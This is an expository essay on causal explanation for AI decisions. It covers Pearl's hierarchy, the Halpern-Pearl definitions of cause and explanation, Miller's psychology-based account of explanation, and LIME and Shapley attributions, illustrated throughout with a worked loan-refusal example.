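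Two models can fit the same records but predict different results from an intervention. Let J be 1 if a borrower has lost a job, M be 1 if the borrower misses a payment, and D be 1 if the borrower defaults, with each 0 otherwise. In one simple model, job loss causes both the missed payment and the default, so M := J and D := J. In the other, job loss causes the missed payment, which causes the default, so M := J and D := M. In both models, borrowers default exactly when they miss a payment. If the lender sets M to 0 by making the payment itself, the first model predicts the same defaults as before, while the second predicts none.

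Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. The lender could ask about late fees at each level.

| Level | Form | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | P(y ∣ x) | How common is default among borrowers who paid late fees? |
| Intervention (doing) | P(y ∣ do(x)) | How common would default be if we waived the fees? |
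| Counterfactual (imagining) | P(yₓ ∣ x′, y′) | This borrower paid the fees and defaulted. Would she have defaulted if we had waived them? |

In the last row, x′ and y′ are what happened, and yₓ is the outcome that would have occurred under x. Each level needs stronger assumptions than the one before. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), association needs only observational data, intervention needs a diagram whose arrows represent causes, and a counterfactual needs the underlying equations. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) adds that questions about interventions usually concern the future, whereas counterfactual questions concern something that has already happened.

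Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. In the imagined trial of late fees, 10 per cent of borrowers defaulted when the lender charged fees and 8 per cent when it waived them. Perhaps the waiver prevented 2 per cent of borrowers from defaulting and caused no defaults. In that case, 20 per cent of those who were charged fees and defaulted would have repaid under the waiver. But perhaps all of them would have repaid, while a different 8 per cent of borrowers would have defaulted because they needed the fee as a reminder to pay. The trial's results fit both possibilities, so they don't determine the chance that a waiver would have prevented a particular borrower's default.

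We can use the equations to compute a counterfactual in three steps, which *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose income affects savings, so S := 0.5I + U, where U stands for everything else that affects savings. Ana has I = 3 and S = 2, so her U must be 0.5 (abduction). To ask what would have happened had she earned £50,000, we replace the equation for income with I := 5 (action). Her savings would then have been 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, and her score 50 + 15 − 20 = 45 (prediction). If income had no effect on savings, the score would have been 40. The original model, in which each figure can change alone, is the right one for asking how the lender's formula treated her application.

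### What counts as an actual cause

A structural model says what would follow from any change, but not which facts caused a particular outcome. Lawyers often use the "but for" test, on which a fact is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred but for that fact. Halpern and Pearl's definition extends this test. A fact X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a given context if it meets three conditions:

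- AC1: X = x and φ both actually occurred.
- AC2: The endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there is another value x′ for X and a setting w′ for W such that (a) φ would not occur if X were x′ and W were w′; and (b) if X stayed at x, φ would still occur with any of the variables in W at their values in w′, even if we held any of the variables in Z at their actual values.
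- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

X can be several variables at once. AC3 prevents "lit a match and sneezed" from counting as the cause of a fire. The setting w′ is a contingency, a supposition about other variables that may be false. Without contingencies, AC2 would just be the "but for" test. Halpern and Pearl call this version preliminary, but say it is very close to their final one.

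Ana's refusal needs no contingency, because each of her three figures passes the simple test.

| Change to Ana's application | Score | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| M = 0 instead of 1 | 30 + 10 − 0 = 40 | Approve |
| I = 5 instead of 3 | 50 + 10 − 20 = 40 | Approve |
| S = 6 instead of 2 | 30 + 30 − 20 = 40 | Approve |

Her missed payment, income and savings are therefore all causes of the refusal. The definition doesn't rank them, and it doesn't support a letter that names the missed payment as the only reason.

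### When either fact would have been enough

A second lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment or earns under £20,000. Cara has missed a payment and earns £15,000. If she had made the payment, the lender would have refused her for her income, and if she had earned enough, it would have refused her for the missed payment. Neither fact passes the "but for" test, yet it would be absurd to tell her that neither contributed to the refusal. Lewis's chains of dependence don't help here. They connected the barman to the crash through the driver's drunkenness, but in Cara's case no intermediate event depended on one fact alone.

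Halpern and Pearl discuss a case of the same form, in which two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest and either match would burn it down. Under their definition, each match is a cause. In Cara's case, under the contingency that she earns enough, the lender would refuse her with the missed payment and approve her without it, so the missed payment is a cause. Her low income is also a cause, by the same argument under the contingency that she had not missed the payment.

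Allowing contingencies that never happened causes problems in other cases. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, the 17 people who voted for A are causes of A's victory and the two who voted for B are not. But if the ballot also lists candidate C, who gets no votes, B's voters become causes of A's victory too. This is because the definition allows a contingency in which eight of A's supporters vote for C, and one of B's voters could then produce a tie by also choosing C.

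*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) therefore restricts AC2. We may hold other variables fixed while we change the supposed cause, but only at their actual values. Part (b) then becomes unnecessary, and B's voters are no longer causes. Holding Cara's income at £15,000 doesn't make the missed payment decisive, so neither fact is a cause by itself. Changing both would have got her approved, so the two together are a cause and each is part of it.

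The 2015 definition thus distinguishes Cara's case from one in which the lender refuses only people who have both problems. In that case, each fact would be a cause by itself under either definition. Halpern thinks that what we ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense. If so, the two definitions differ less about Cara than they seem to, and it would be fair to tell her that both facts contributed, though neither definition implies that fixing one of them would be enough.

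### What the listener already knows

Halpern and Pearl argue in the second part of *Causes and Explanations* that an explanation, unlike a cause, depends on who is asking. One of their examples is a man with lung cancer who had worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer but doesn't know about the man's job needs to be told about the job, while someone who already knows about the job needs to be told how asbestos fibres lead to cancer.

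Let K be the set of contexts that a listener considers possible. A fact X = x explains φ to that listener if it meets four conditions:

- EX1: φ occurs in every context in K, so the listener accepts that it happened.
- EX2: In every context in K where X = x is true, it meets AC1 and AC2 for φ.
- EX3: X is minimal, so no part of it meets EX2.
- EX4: X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so the listener learns something.

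Suppose Cara's brother knows the second lender's rule and that the lender refused her, but not why. He considers three contexts possible: a missed payment, a low income, or both. A missed payment and a low income then each explain the refusal to him. The definition does not require an explanation to be true, but Halpern and Pearl say this requirement is easy to add.

EX4 also means that some listeners need no explanation. Suppose a clerk knows the first lender's formula, Ana's income and savings, and that the lender refused her. If he also knows that she has missed at most one payment, he can work out that she missed one, because with none missed she would have scored 40 and been accepted. That leaves only one possible context, so no fact about her case would be new to him.

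Ana may instead know her own figures but not the formula. Harding and colleagues' theory did not yet cover listeners like her, but Halpern and Pearl have a more general definition for people who are unsure of the model itself. Their definition allows an explanation to include how the variables are connected, so the lender could tell Ana that each missed payment takes 20 points off her score.

Some problems with the definition of explanation come from changing the definition of a cause that it relies on. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, combine the four conditions with the 2015 definition and find that explanations often include irrelevant facts. Cara's brother would run into this if she had both problems. The missed payment would not be a cause by itself, so it would fail EX2. "She missed a payment and her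 income was not low" would pass, although the second half explains nothing. Halpern later revised the conditions so that an explanation needs to include only part of a cause, provided that the explanation would be enough to bring about the outcome in every context the listener considers possible. The missed payment then explains the refusal without the irrelevant fact about her income.

### Why Ana but not Ben

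The computer scientist Tim Miller added foils to this framework. His *Contrastive Explanation* (2018, published in a journal in 2021) distinguishes two kinds of question. "Why did the lender refuse Ana rather than approve her?" compares what happened with something that did not. "Why did the lender refuse Ana but approve Ben?" compares two things that both happened, in different contexts.

When a "but" question is about two outcomes produced by the same model, a contrastive cause is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. X = x must be at least part of a cause of the first outcome, and X = y at least part of a cause of the second. No variable can have the same value in both, which is Miller's version of Lipton's Difference Condition. The pair must also include as many variables as these requirements allow.

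The causes of Ana's refusal are I = 3, S = 2 and M = 1. Ben scored exactly 40, so any worse figure would have lost him the loan, and the causes of his approval are I = 3, S = 2 and M = 0. Income and savings are excluded from the answer because their values are the same in both cases. That leaves ⟨M = 1, M = 0⟩, so the missed payment is the only answer, as it was under Lipton's own condition.

The "rather than" question has more than one answer. Under Miller's definition for that case, an answer is a change that could have produced the foil, and all three rows of Ana's table describe such a change.

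The philosopher Dennis Temple argued that the contrastive question "why P rather than Q?" only asks why P and not-Q are true. Miller replies with the example of a program that identifies insects in pictures. If someone asks why it called a picture a bee rather than a fly, we can answer that the insect has four wings and not two, even if we know none of its other features and so couldn't list the causes of the program's output. Similarly, a clerk who knows that Ana's and Ben's files differ only in the missed payment can answer the question about them without knowing what either of them earns.

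Ana and Ben are an easy case, however, because they differ in only one respect. Imagine another approved applicant who has Ben's income, no missed payments and £3,000 in savings, and so scores 45. Ana's savings of £2,000 are a cause of her refusal, since she would have been approved with £6,000. The other applicant's savings of £3,000 are a cause of the approval, since £1,000 would have led to a refusal. Miller's definition therefore gives the difference in savings as a second answer, even though removing that difference would have changed neither decision. With £3,000, Ana would have scored 25 and still been refused, and with £2,000 the other applicant would still have been approved. An explainer could catch this by checking whether Ana would be approved with the other applicant's value for each factor in turn.

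Miller also defines contrastive explanation, by adding conditions on what the listener knows that closely follow EX1 to EX4. McAreavey and Liu show that this definition has the same problems as the original four conditions and makes them worse. They propose two replacements based on later definitions.

### How the verdict depends on the model

In all these definitions, a fact is a cause only relative to a model. Only endogenous variables can be causes, so the lender's threshold of 40 is not a cause of Ana's refusal in the model above, where it is part of an equation. If the threshold had its own variable, it would be a cause, because Ana would have been approved with a threshold of 20. A lender that models only its applicants' features will therefore find causes only among those features. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model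 better represents the situation, and they point out that people argue about this in court. That seems right, but it means the calculation can't settle a dispute about what belongs in the model.

Adding variables to a model can also change which factors count as causes, even when the lender's decisions stay the same. Suppose the second lender's program checks for missed payments first and stops if it finds one. It refuses the same people as before. But if the model includes a variable for whether the program refused someone at the income check, Cara's missed payment becomes the only cause. The program never reached her income, so the actual value of that variable is "no". If we hold it at that value, she would have been approved without the missed payment. Halpern uses the same reasoning for two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so her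 throw is the cause, even though Billy's rock would otherwise have broken it.

Adding a variable to a causal model can create an explanation where there was none. In one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, a television has sound but no picture, sometimes for reasons nobody understands. The missing picture may have no explanation while those reasons stay among the exogenous variables, but an endogenous variable that represents them can explain it. Halpern and Pearl compare this to explaining mysterious events by invoking gods, or to naming a cluster of symptoms.

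What counts as a cause also depends on the values a variable can take. Halpern considers two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant in a river where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the first company is a cause. Under the earlier definition, the second company is also a cause if the first could have dumped an amount such as 50 kilograms, but not if the first could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing. The 2015 definition has a similar weakness in Ana's case. If the lender's form recorded savings only up to £5,000, the best score she could reach by changing that entry would be 35, and her savings would no longer be a cause. Her savings would still be a cause under the earlier definition, because if she had earned £40,000, the lender would have approved her with savings of £5,000 and refused her with £2,000.

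Structural equations also leave out what is normal. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that there must be more to causality than these equations. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. Under the earlier definition, the antidote is a cause of the person's survival, because it would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed ignoring any imagined situation that is less normal than the actual one, which would exclude the poisoned coffee. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote by itself is not a cause even when normality is ignored, but some variants of the story still require normality.

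For Ana, this would make the answer depend on the other applicants. If few of them earn £50,000 and most have missed no payments, it would be less normal for her to earn £50,000 and more normal for her to have missed no payments. Her income would no longer count as a cause, but the missed payment still would. If most applicants earned £50,000, her income would count too. This is closer to how people talk about causes, but somebody has to decide which group determines what is normal.

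Finally, the calculation can be slow. Testing Ana's three figures took three sums, but when no single change is enough, we may have to search for the right variables to hold fixed. The number of possible sets doubles with each variable, so with 30 variables there are more than a billion. Halpern proves that, under his 2015 definition, deciding whether a single fact is a cause is NP-complete. We can check a proposed set quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly in a large model. Computer scientists believe the problem is even harder under the earlier definitions. A large neural network has far too many internal quantities for such a search, which is one reason to look for a simpler causal model that describes it correctly.

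## Miller's case for using research on how people explain

Ana's missed payment, income and savings all caused her refusal under Halpern and Pearl's definition. A clerk explaining the refusal to her would probably mention only one or two of these causes, and would choose them without calculating anything. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people make such choices. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) argues that their results should guide explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to let people understand why an AI system produced an output.

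Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for his 2019 journal paper. He thought most XAI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, although other fields had studied the question for much longer. He focuses on everyday explanation, which tells someone why a particular event happened, such as why a system made a certain decision. He discusses scientific explanations of general patterns only where they help him understand everyday explanation.

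Miller uses the word "explanation" for three things. The first is the cognitive process of working out the causes of an event and selecting some of them. The second is the product of that process, which is the answer itself. The third is the social process of giving another person enough information to understand the causes. A system that displays every cause it has found has done only the part of this work that Miller calls causal attribution. He thinks much of XAI had concentrated on that part because it is often the easiest.

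### What XAI researchers were reading

A small survey gives some support to Miller's complaint about intuition. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) borrowed an argument from Alan Cooper, who had blamed badly designed software on programmers designing it for themselves, which he called "the inmates running the asylum". Miller and his co-authors suspected that XAI researchers were likewise building explanations for other researchers.

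Miller and his colleagues reviewed 23 papers that people in the field had recommended for a 2017 workshop. They left out one paper, a survey of psychological research, and judged 17 of the others to be about explainable AI. Eleven of the 17 cited no experimental research on how people explain, and only one based its method on such research. Fourteen of the 17 presented something that could be tested, and four of those tested it with data on human behaviour.

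Miller and colleagues call the survey illustrative, and they didn't choose the papers themselves. But it measures what researchers cited, not how good their explanations were. A paper by Ribeiro and co-authors scored zero for its use of psychology even though they had run their own experiments on how people judge explanations. Miller and colleagues praise that work. To show that neglecting psychology does harm, they would need to compare explanations designed with and without the use of psychology.

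### Asking why this rather than that

Miller's first finding is that people ask and answer why-questions by contrast. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. Lewis and Lipton had argued for this from examples, and Miller adds experimental evidence. In a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, some participants described robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a category. The first group mentioned more features overall, while the second concentrated on features that distinguished the categories.

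Miller shows what this requires of a system with the imaginary program from his bee-and-fly example, which sorts pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. These are some of the features it uses:

| Feature | Spider | Beetle | Bee | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Eyes | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Wings | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A user asks why a program labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle. The explanation is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, and it leaves out the animal's other features. If the question were about a fly and a beetle, the explanation would have to mention the eyes, because the two have the same number of legs and wings.

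Users often ask only "Why is this a spider?" without naming a foil, so the system has to infer one. Miller suggests that it could use the normal case as the foil. For Ana, that might be an applicant with a typical income, typical savings and no missed payments.

Not everyone accepts that all why-questions have a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that people who are merely curious may want the whole chain of events that led to a fact. Even when there is a clear foil, people may want to know more than what differed. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that participants preferred explanations citing several jointly sufficient factors to those citing only the factor that differed. Someone with that preference who asked why the lender refused Ana but approved Ben would want to hear that she missed a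 payment and that her income and savings were too low to make up for it.

### How people choose among causes

A contrastive question often has several possible answers. A spider differs from a beetle in its legs, eyes and wings, but the program mentions only the legs. Miller's second finding is that people rarely give or expect all the causes of an event. They select one or two, and their choices are biased in regular ways.

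In a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who died when his car was hit by a truck driven by a teenager who had taken drugs. In one version Mr Jones had driven home by an unusual route to enjoy the view, and in the other he had taken his usual route but left work early. Participants imagined that they were his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "If only". Those who had read about the unusual route were more likely to wish he had taken his usual one, and those who had read about the early departure were more likely to wish he had left on time. When participants instead imagined that they were the teenager's relatives, they more often wished the teenager had acted differently.

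Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed that people explain events by citing abnormal conditions. Faulty seals seem to explain why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, while oxygen in the air does not, though both were necessary. Oxygen is present at every shuttle launch, but few shuttles have faulty seals.

Breaking a rule can also make an action seem abnormal. Samland and Waldmann described a department where assistants may take pens from a cupboard but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one pen, and none are left. Participants gave the professor's action a causal rating more than three times as high as the assistant's. Hilton suggests that people in such studies take "cause" to mean "responsible". If he is right, some of these experiments measure how people assign blame as much as how they explain events.

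People also favour deliberate actions. Girotto and colleagues told participants about Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious; she later died. He had stopped at a bar, and events outside his control, such as unusual traffic, had also delayed him. When asked what they would change, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. In another study, people considered ice on a road a better explanation of an accident if someone had deliberately sprayed water there than if the water had come from a storm.

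Miller's slides in *Explainable AI* (2021) rank these preferences for a system to follow, with human intention first, then abnormal events, then recent ones. The preferences could conflict in Ana's case. If most applicants have missed no payments, her missed payment is abnormal, and it may look more like her own doing than her income does. But someone at the lender deliberately set the threshold at 40, and that decision should come first if the lender counts it among the causes.

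Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure that depends less on such judgements. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Cara had a missed payment and a low income, and either was enough for the second lender to refuse her. Removing one would make the other decisive, so each has a responsibility of ½. Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the measure with teams whose members each counted triangles in a picture. It predicted how people divided responsibility for the team's result better than two simpler models did. However, it wouldn't help a clerk choose what to tell Ana, because her missed payment, income and savings each have a responsibility of 1.

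### Reasons for intentional actions

People explain deliberate actions differently from accidents. Miller considers the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory of how they do this the most complete. Malle distinguishes three ways to explain a deliberate action, such as Ana's decision to apply for a loan. "She wanted to repair her car" is a reason explanation, which gives a desire or belief in light of which she acted. "She grew up in a family that borrowed" is a causal history of reasons, which gives the background that led to her reasons. "The lender's website was easy to use" is an enabling factor, which explains what helped her apply but not why she wanted to. For unintentional behaviour, such as tripping on a step, people just give causes.

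O'Laughlin and Malle tested part of this theory by asking people to explain what groups did. When asked why everyone in a department store had come that day, participants tended to give background, such as a sale. When asked about a group of friends, they tended to give a shared intention, such as wanting to spend the day shopping together. People seem to look for an intention when they think somebody formed one.

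People may also attribute intentions to things that have none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. Viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller concludes that people will expect software's explanations of its behavior to use the same terms.

### Simplicity and probability

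Miller states his third finding as "probabilities probably don't matter", though he adds that truth and likelihood are important. It combines a claim about statistics in explanations with one about how people judge which explanation is best.

A statistical pattern usually makes a poor explanation unless we also know what causes the pattern. A student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50 per cent. But a statistic can be a good explanation when it also gives a cause. When the user of the arthropod program asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider". Those labels led the program to associate eight legs with spiders.

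Miller also claims that people do not always prefer the most probable explanation. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had stopped exercising, had glandular fever and had a stomach virus. But they may have thought that three separate problems were less likely to occur together than a pregnancy, in which case they were choosing the more probable explanation.

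Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, separated the two by telling people how common each disease was. Her participants diagnosed an alien with two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two diseases could explain one each. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, they chose the single disease. When two diseases were the more probable explanation, many still chose one, and two diseases had to be about four times as probable before people preferred them. This preference for a single disease was weaker when Lombrozo told participants directly how often the two diseases occurred together.

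In his slides, Miller assigns a probability to each possible cause in Cheryl's case: 80 per cent that she has stopped exercising, 50 per cent each for glandular fever and a stomach virus, and 15 per cent for pregnancy. If the first three are independent, the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. A doctor who chose pregnancy because it was simpler would therefore choose the less probable explanation.

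This preference isn't necessarily irrational. According to *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, people use simplicity to estimate probabilities when they lack clear information about them. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest this may be because most diseases are rare, so having one is generally more likely than having two.

Later results show that the preference for simple explanations depends on the situation. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* reports that simplicity had little or no effect, and suggests this was because the researchers had stated the joint probability. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects, but only modestly when explaining one effect. With a third causal structure, they preferred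 the more complex explanation. A designer therefore can't assume that the simplest explanation will always seem best, and can sometimes correct the bias by giving people the relevant probability.

### Explanation as conversation

Miller's fourth finding is that explanations are social. He relies mainly on Hilton, who pointed out in 1990 that when people explain something, they always explain it to someone. In Hilton's model, the explainer first works out why an event happened and then tells the other person what will resolve their puzzlement.

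Hilton held that explanations follow the rules the philosopher Paul Grice had set out for cooperative conversation, known as Grice's maxims:

- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Harding and colleagues' communication-first theory expressed similar ideas mathematically, but Miller cites simpler work, including an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues. Participants received a report describing George, who had been charged with assault after a fight at school, and the circumstances of the fight. They then explained the assault to a partner they believed already knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. They adapted their explanations by choosing unusual facts that they thought the partner didn't know.

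Irrelevant information can do harm too. Tetlock and Boettger told people how many hours a week a student called David spent studying, and asked them to predict his grades. Those who also received irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions. They predicted better grades than people without the extra facts if David studied for three hours a week, and worse grades if he studied for 31. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants heard that the facts had been picked at random. The participants in the original experiment seem to have assumed that they would be told only relevant facts. Miller infers that a long list of causes may weaken the effect of the important ones. This is plausible, but the experiments tested people's predictions rather than how well they understood an explanation.

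The conversation with the arthropod program shows how much this requires of a system. After hearing that the animal has eight legs, the user asks how the program knows, and it highlights the legs it counted. Later the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that its job is only to classify arthropods. After earlier questions about the program's categories and training, the user is now asking about its counting and its purpose. The program has to identify which of these the user means and keep track of what it has already told them. Miller thinks a system needs a separate model of its own decision-making to do this, and accepts that this model may only approximate the original.

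### From describing people to designing systems

Even if Miller correctly describes how people explain things, computers shouldn't necessarily do the same, because people explain badly in some ways. Leddo and colleagues found that participants considered "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" a more likely explanation of his trip to a restaurant than "Fred was hungry", although two facts together can't be more probable than one of them alone. A system that imitated people's explanations might repeat this mistake.

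Miller's claim is more limited than the objection implies. He calls research on people a good place to start, says the models will need refining, and accepts that his findings won't suit every application. In his slides, he tells researchers to validate their explanations on human behaviour at some point. He also sees a practical reason to copy some human biases, because a system can search many possible causes faster if it starts with those a person would consider.

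A better reply, I think, would separate the evidence about explainers from the evidence about listeners.

A designer need not choose causes the way a clerk would, but Ana will interpret a letter from the lender much as she would a clerk's explanation. If the letter mentions only her missed payment, she will probably infer, correctly, that nothing else needed to change. Cara would infer the same from the same letter, but she would be wrong, because her income alone was enough for a refusal. The lender has to know about Grice's maxims to avoid misleading Cara, whether or not it wants its software to sound human.

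### When a convincing explanation is less accurate

Miller concedes that if the aim is to make people trust a system, it may be better to give "a less likely explanation that is more convincing". This concession is a problem for his argument. He recognises that in such cases the system's goal differs from that of the user, who wants to understand the decision.

This conflicts with Grice's maxim of quality and with Lewis, who holds that pleasing the audience doesn't make a false explanation any better. It also fits poorly with Miller's remark that a system explaining its own decision is certain of the causes. A doctor diagnosing Cheryl has to choose between uncertain explanations, and may reasonably consider simplicity as well as probability. But the lender knows its own formula, so if it gave Ana an explanation that didn't match, the explanation would be false. Large neural networks are harder,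 because nobody may know exactly what produced an output, but this also makes a convincing story more dangerous because it is harder to check.

People's satisfaction is a weak safeguard against uninformative explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites research by Langer and colleagues in which people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. They noticed when there was no explanation, but a "placebic" one, which has the form of an explanation but little content, could satisfy them.

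Miller distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but need not describe how the system reached it. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose systems that use language models to tell a nurse or doctor why a recommendation makes sense, in terms adapted to the reader. Where appropriate, these systems would favour an answer that is plausible in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm. Such an answer could be medically sound even if the system had recommended a drug for some other reason. It would then be a justification in Miller's sense, and a doctor who took it for an explanation could miss a fault in the system. Meske and colleagues acknowledge the problem of keeping explanations faithful to what produced the output, and discuss it as a matter of governance.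 Their evidence comes from interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, so it shows more about what people want than about whether these explanations would improve their decisions.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the same conflict in software that identifies fake reviews. Participants called narrative explanations coherent and human-like, and said highlighting was opaque and seemed arbitrary. The researchers warn that an explanation can be faithful to the model but useless to people, or helpful to people but only loosely connected with what the model did. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) builds on Miller to propose measures of how closely an explanation resembles a narrative, though a high score wouldn't show that the narrative was true.

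### Whether software has reasons

Much of Miller's evidence concerns how people explain other people's behavior. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film described triangles as having intentions, though the triangles had none. Similarly, Ana might find it natural to hear that the lender's model "wanted" to avoid risky borrowers. But the model is a formula that only adds and subtracts, so an explanation that listed its desires would be false.

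The objection is weaker for software that represents goals explicitly. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, apply Miller's survey to a program that schedules nurses. The program has 20 policies, most of them nurses' preferences, and adds a penalty for each one it breaks. The penalty for an understaffed shift is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so a shift that needs three nurses but has one adds 5 + 2 = 7 points. The penalty for ignoring a preference is 3 points.

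When a user asks why the program made an assignment, the program works out what would have happened otherwise and checks for penalties. It can then answer that it gave a nurse the day shift because the alternative would have broken a policy. This explanation is contrastive and short, and it resembles a reason explanation in Malle's sense. But because the program does compare penalties when it makes a schedule, the explanation describes the computation and doesn't depend on treating the program as a person.

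Art history is a less straightforward case. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) uses Miller's account to study explanations of models that connect pictures with text, partly because art historians also arrive at meanings through dialogue. This similarity may be a good reason to present explanations as part of a discussion, but it doesn't show that the models interpret a painting as a historian does.

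### Different listeners, different explanations

Ahn, Alikhani and their co-authors (2025) challenge Miller's first two findings most directly, in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*. They analysed responses from 698 people in the United States, who each read about one of six decisions, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and then ranked six explanations of it. One explanation was complete, listing all the relevant factors. Others identified what would have changed the outcome, or compared the person with someone who had got a different outcome, with someone who had got the same one, or with their own past.

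Overall, people rated the complete explanation highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness and trust. But for the refused loan, the most popular explanations were the one that said what would have got the applicant the loan and the one that compared her with a successful applicant. Ahn and Alikhani conclude that contrastive and selective explanations are not better in general, and that their value depends on the decision and the person.

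Miller could reply that even a "complete" explanation in this study covered only a handful of factors, while his claim was that people don't want the whole causal history of an event. The participants also ranked explanations of imaginary decisions, which shows what they liked, not what they understood. Some liked explanations that mentioned factors they already thought important. In the loan case, several were sure that the decision must depend on income or employment. This fits other research Miller cites, which found that people prefer explanations consistent with their beliefs. It is also a reason not to choose explanations by popularity, since these participants might have liked an explanation that mentioned income even if the lender had ignored it.

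The results still count against giving everyone the shortest contrast. Auditors and engineers often need more than everyday listeners do. To find out whether the lender treats some group of applicants unfairly, an auditor needs the formula, the threshold and the results for many applicants, not just one letter about one missed payment. Miller limited his survey to everyday explanation, so this doesn't refute him, but it limits how far designers can apply his findings. The lender could give Ana the short answer and the auditor the full record, as long as both describe the same computation.

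## Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations as causal claims

A clerk can explain Ana's refusal from a formula with three terms. Most models are far too large to explain that way, so researchers have developed methods that change a model's inputs, record how its output responds, and summarise the results, without examining its internal workings. Some produce a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers dividing the output among the input features. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have to differ for the model to give another output. Both make causal claims, since they describe how an output depends on an input, but it is often hard to tell which change they describe.

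### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. To explain how a program classified an email, LIME makes many copies of the email with some words removed at random, and runs the program on each. It then fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

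Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the program's output for it, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. The user limits g to a few words, and the coefficients of those words are the explanation. The coefficients estimate how the output would change if this email were altered slightly.

In one test, a program sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of new posts correctly, but LIME showed that it had relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it described the program correctly, though it was not an account of why people write about religion.

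A user of LIME has to decide what counts as close. If we vary Ana's figures only slightly, every copy scores below 40 and the lender's model refuses them all, so none of her figures seems to matter. If we vary them more, some copies get approved, and the coefficients then depend on how much weight we give those copies. This problem disappears if we explain her score instead of the decision, because the score is already linear. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even near the case. Random sampling also adds some uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) pointed out early on.

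### Dividing a score among its inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. To apply them to Ana, we start with a reference applicant and switch the features to Ana's values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. A feature's contribution can depend on when we switch it, so its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

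φᵢ = Σ [|T|!(n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum covers every set T of features other than i, and n is the number of features. v(T) is the output when the features in T have Ana's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i.

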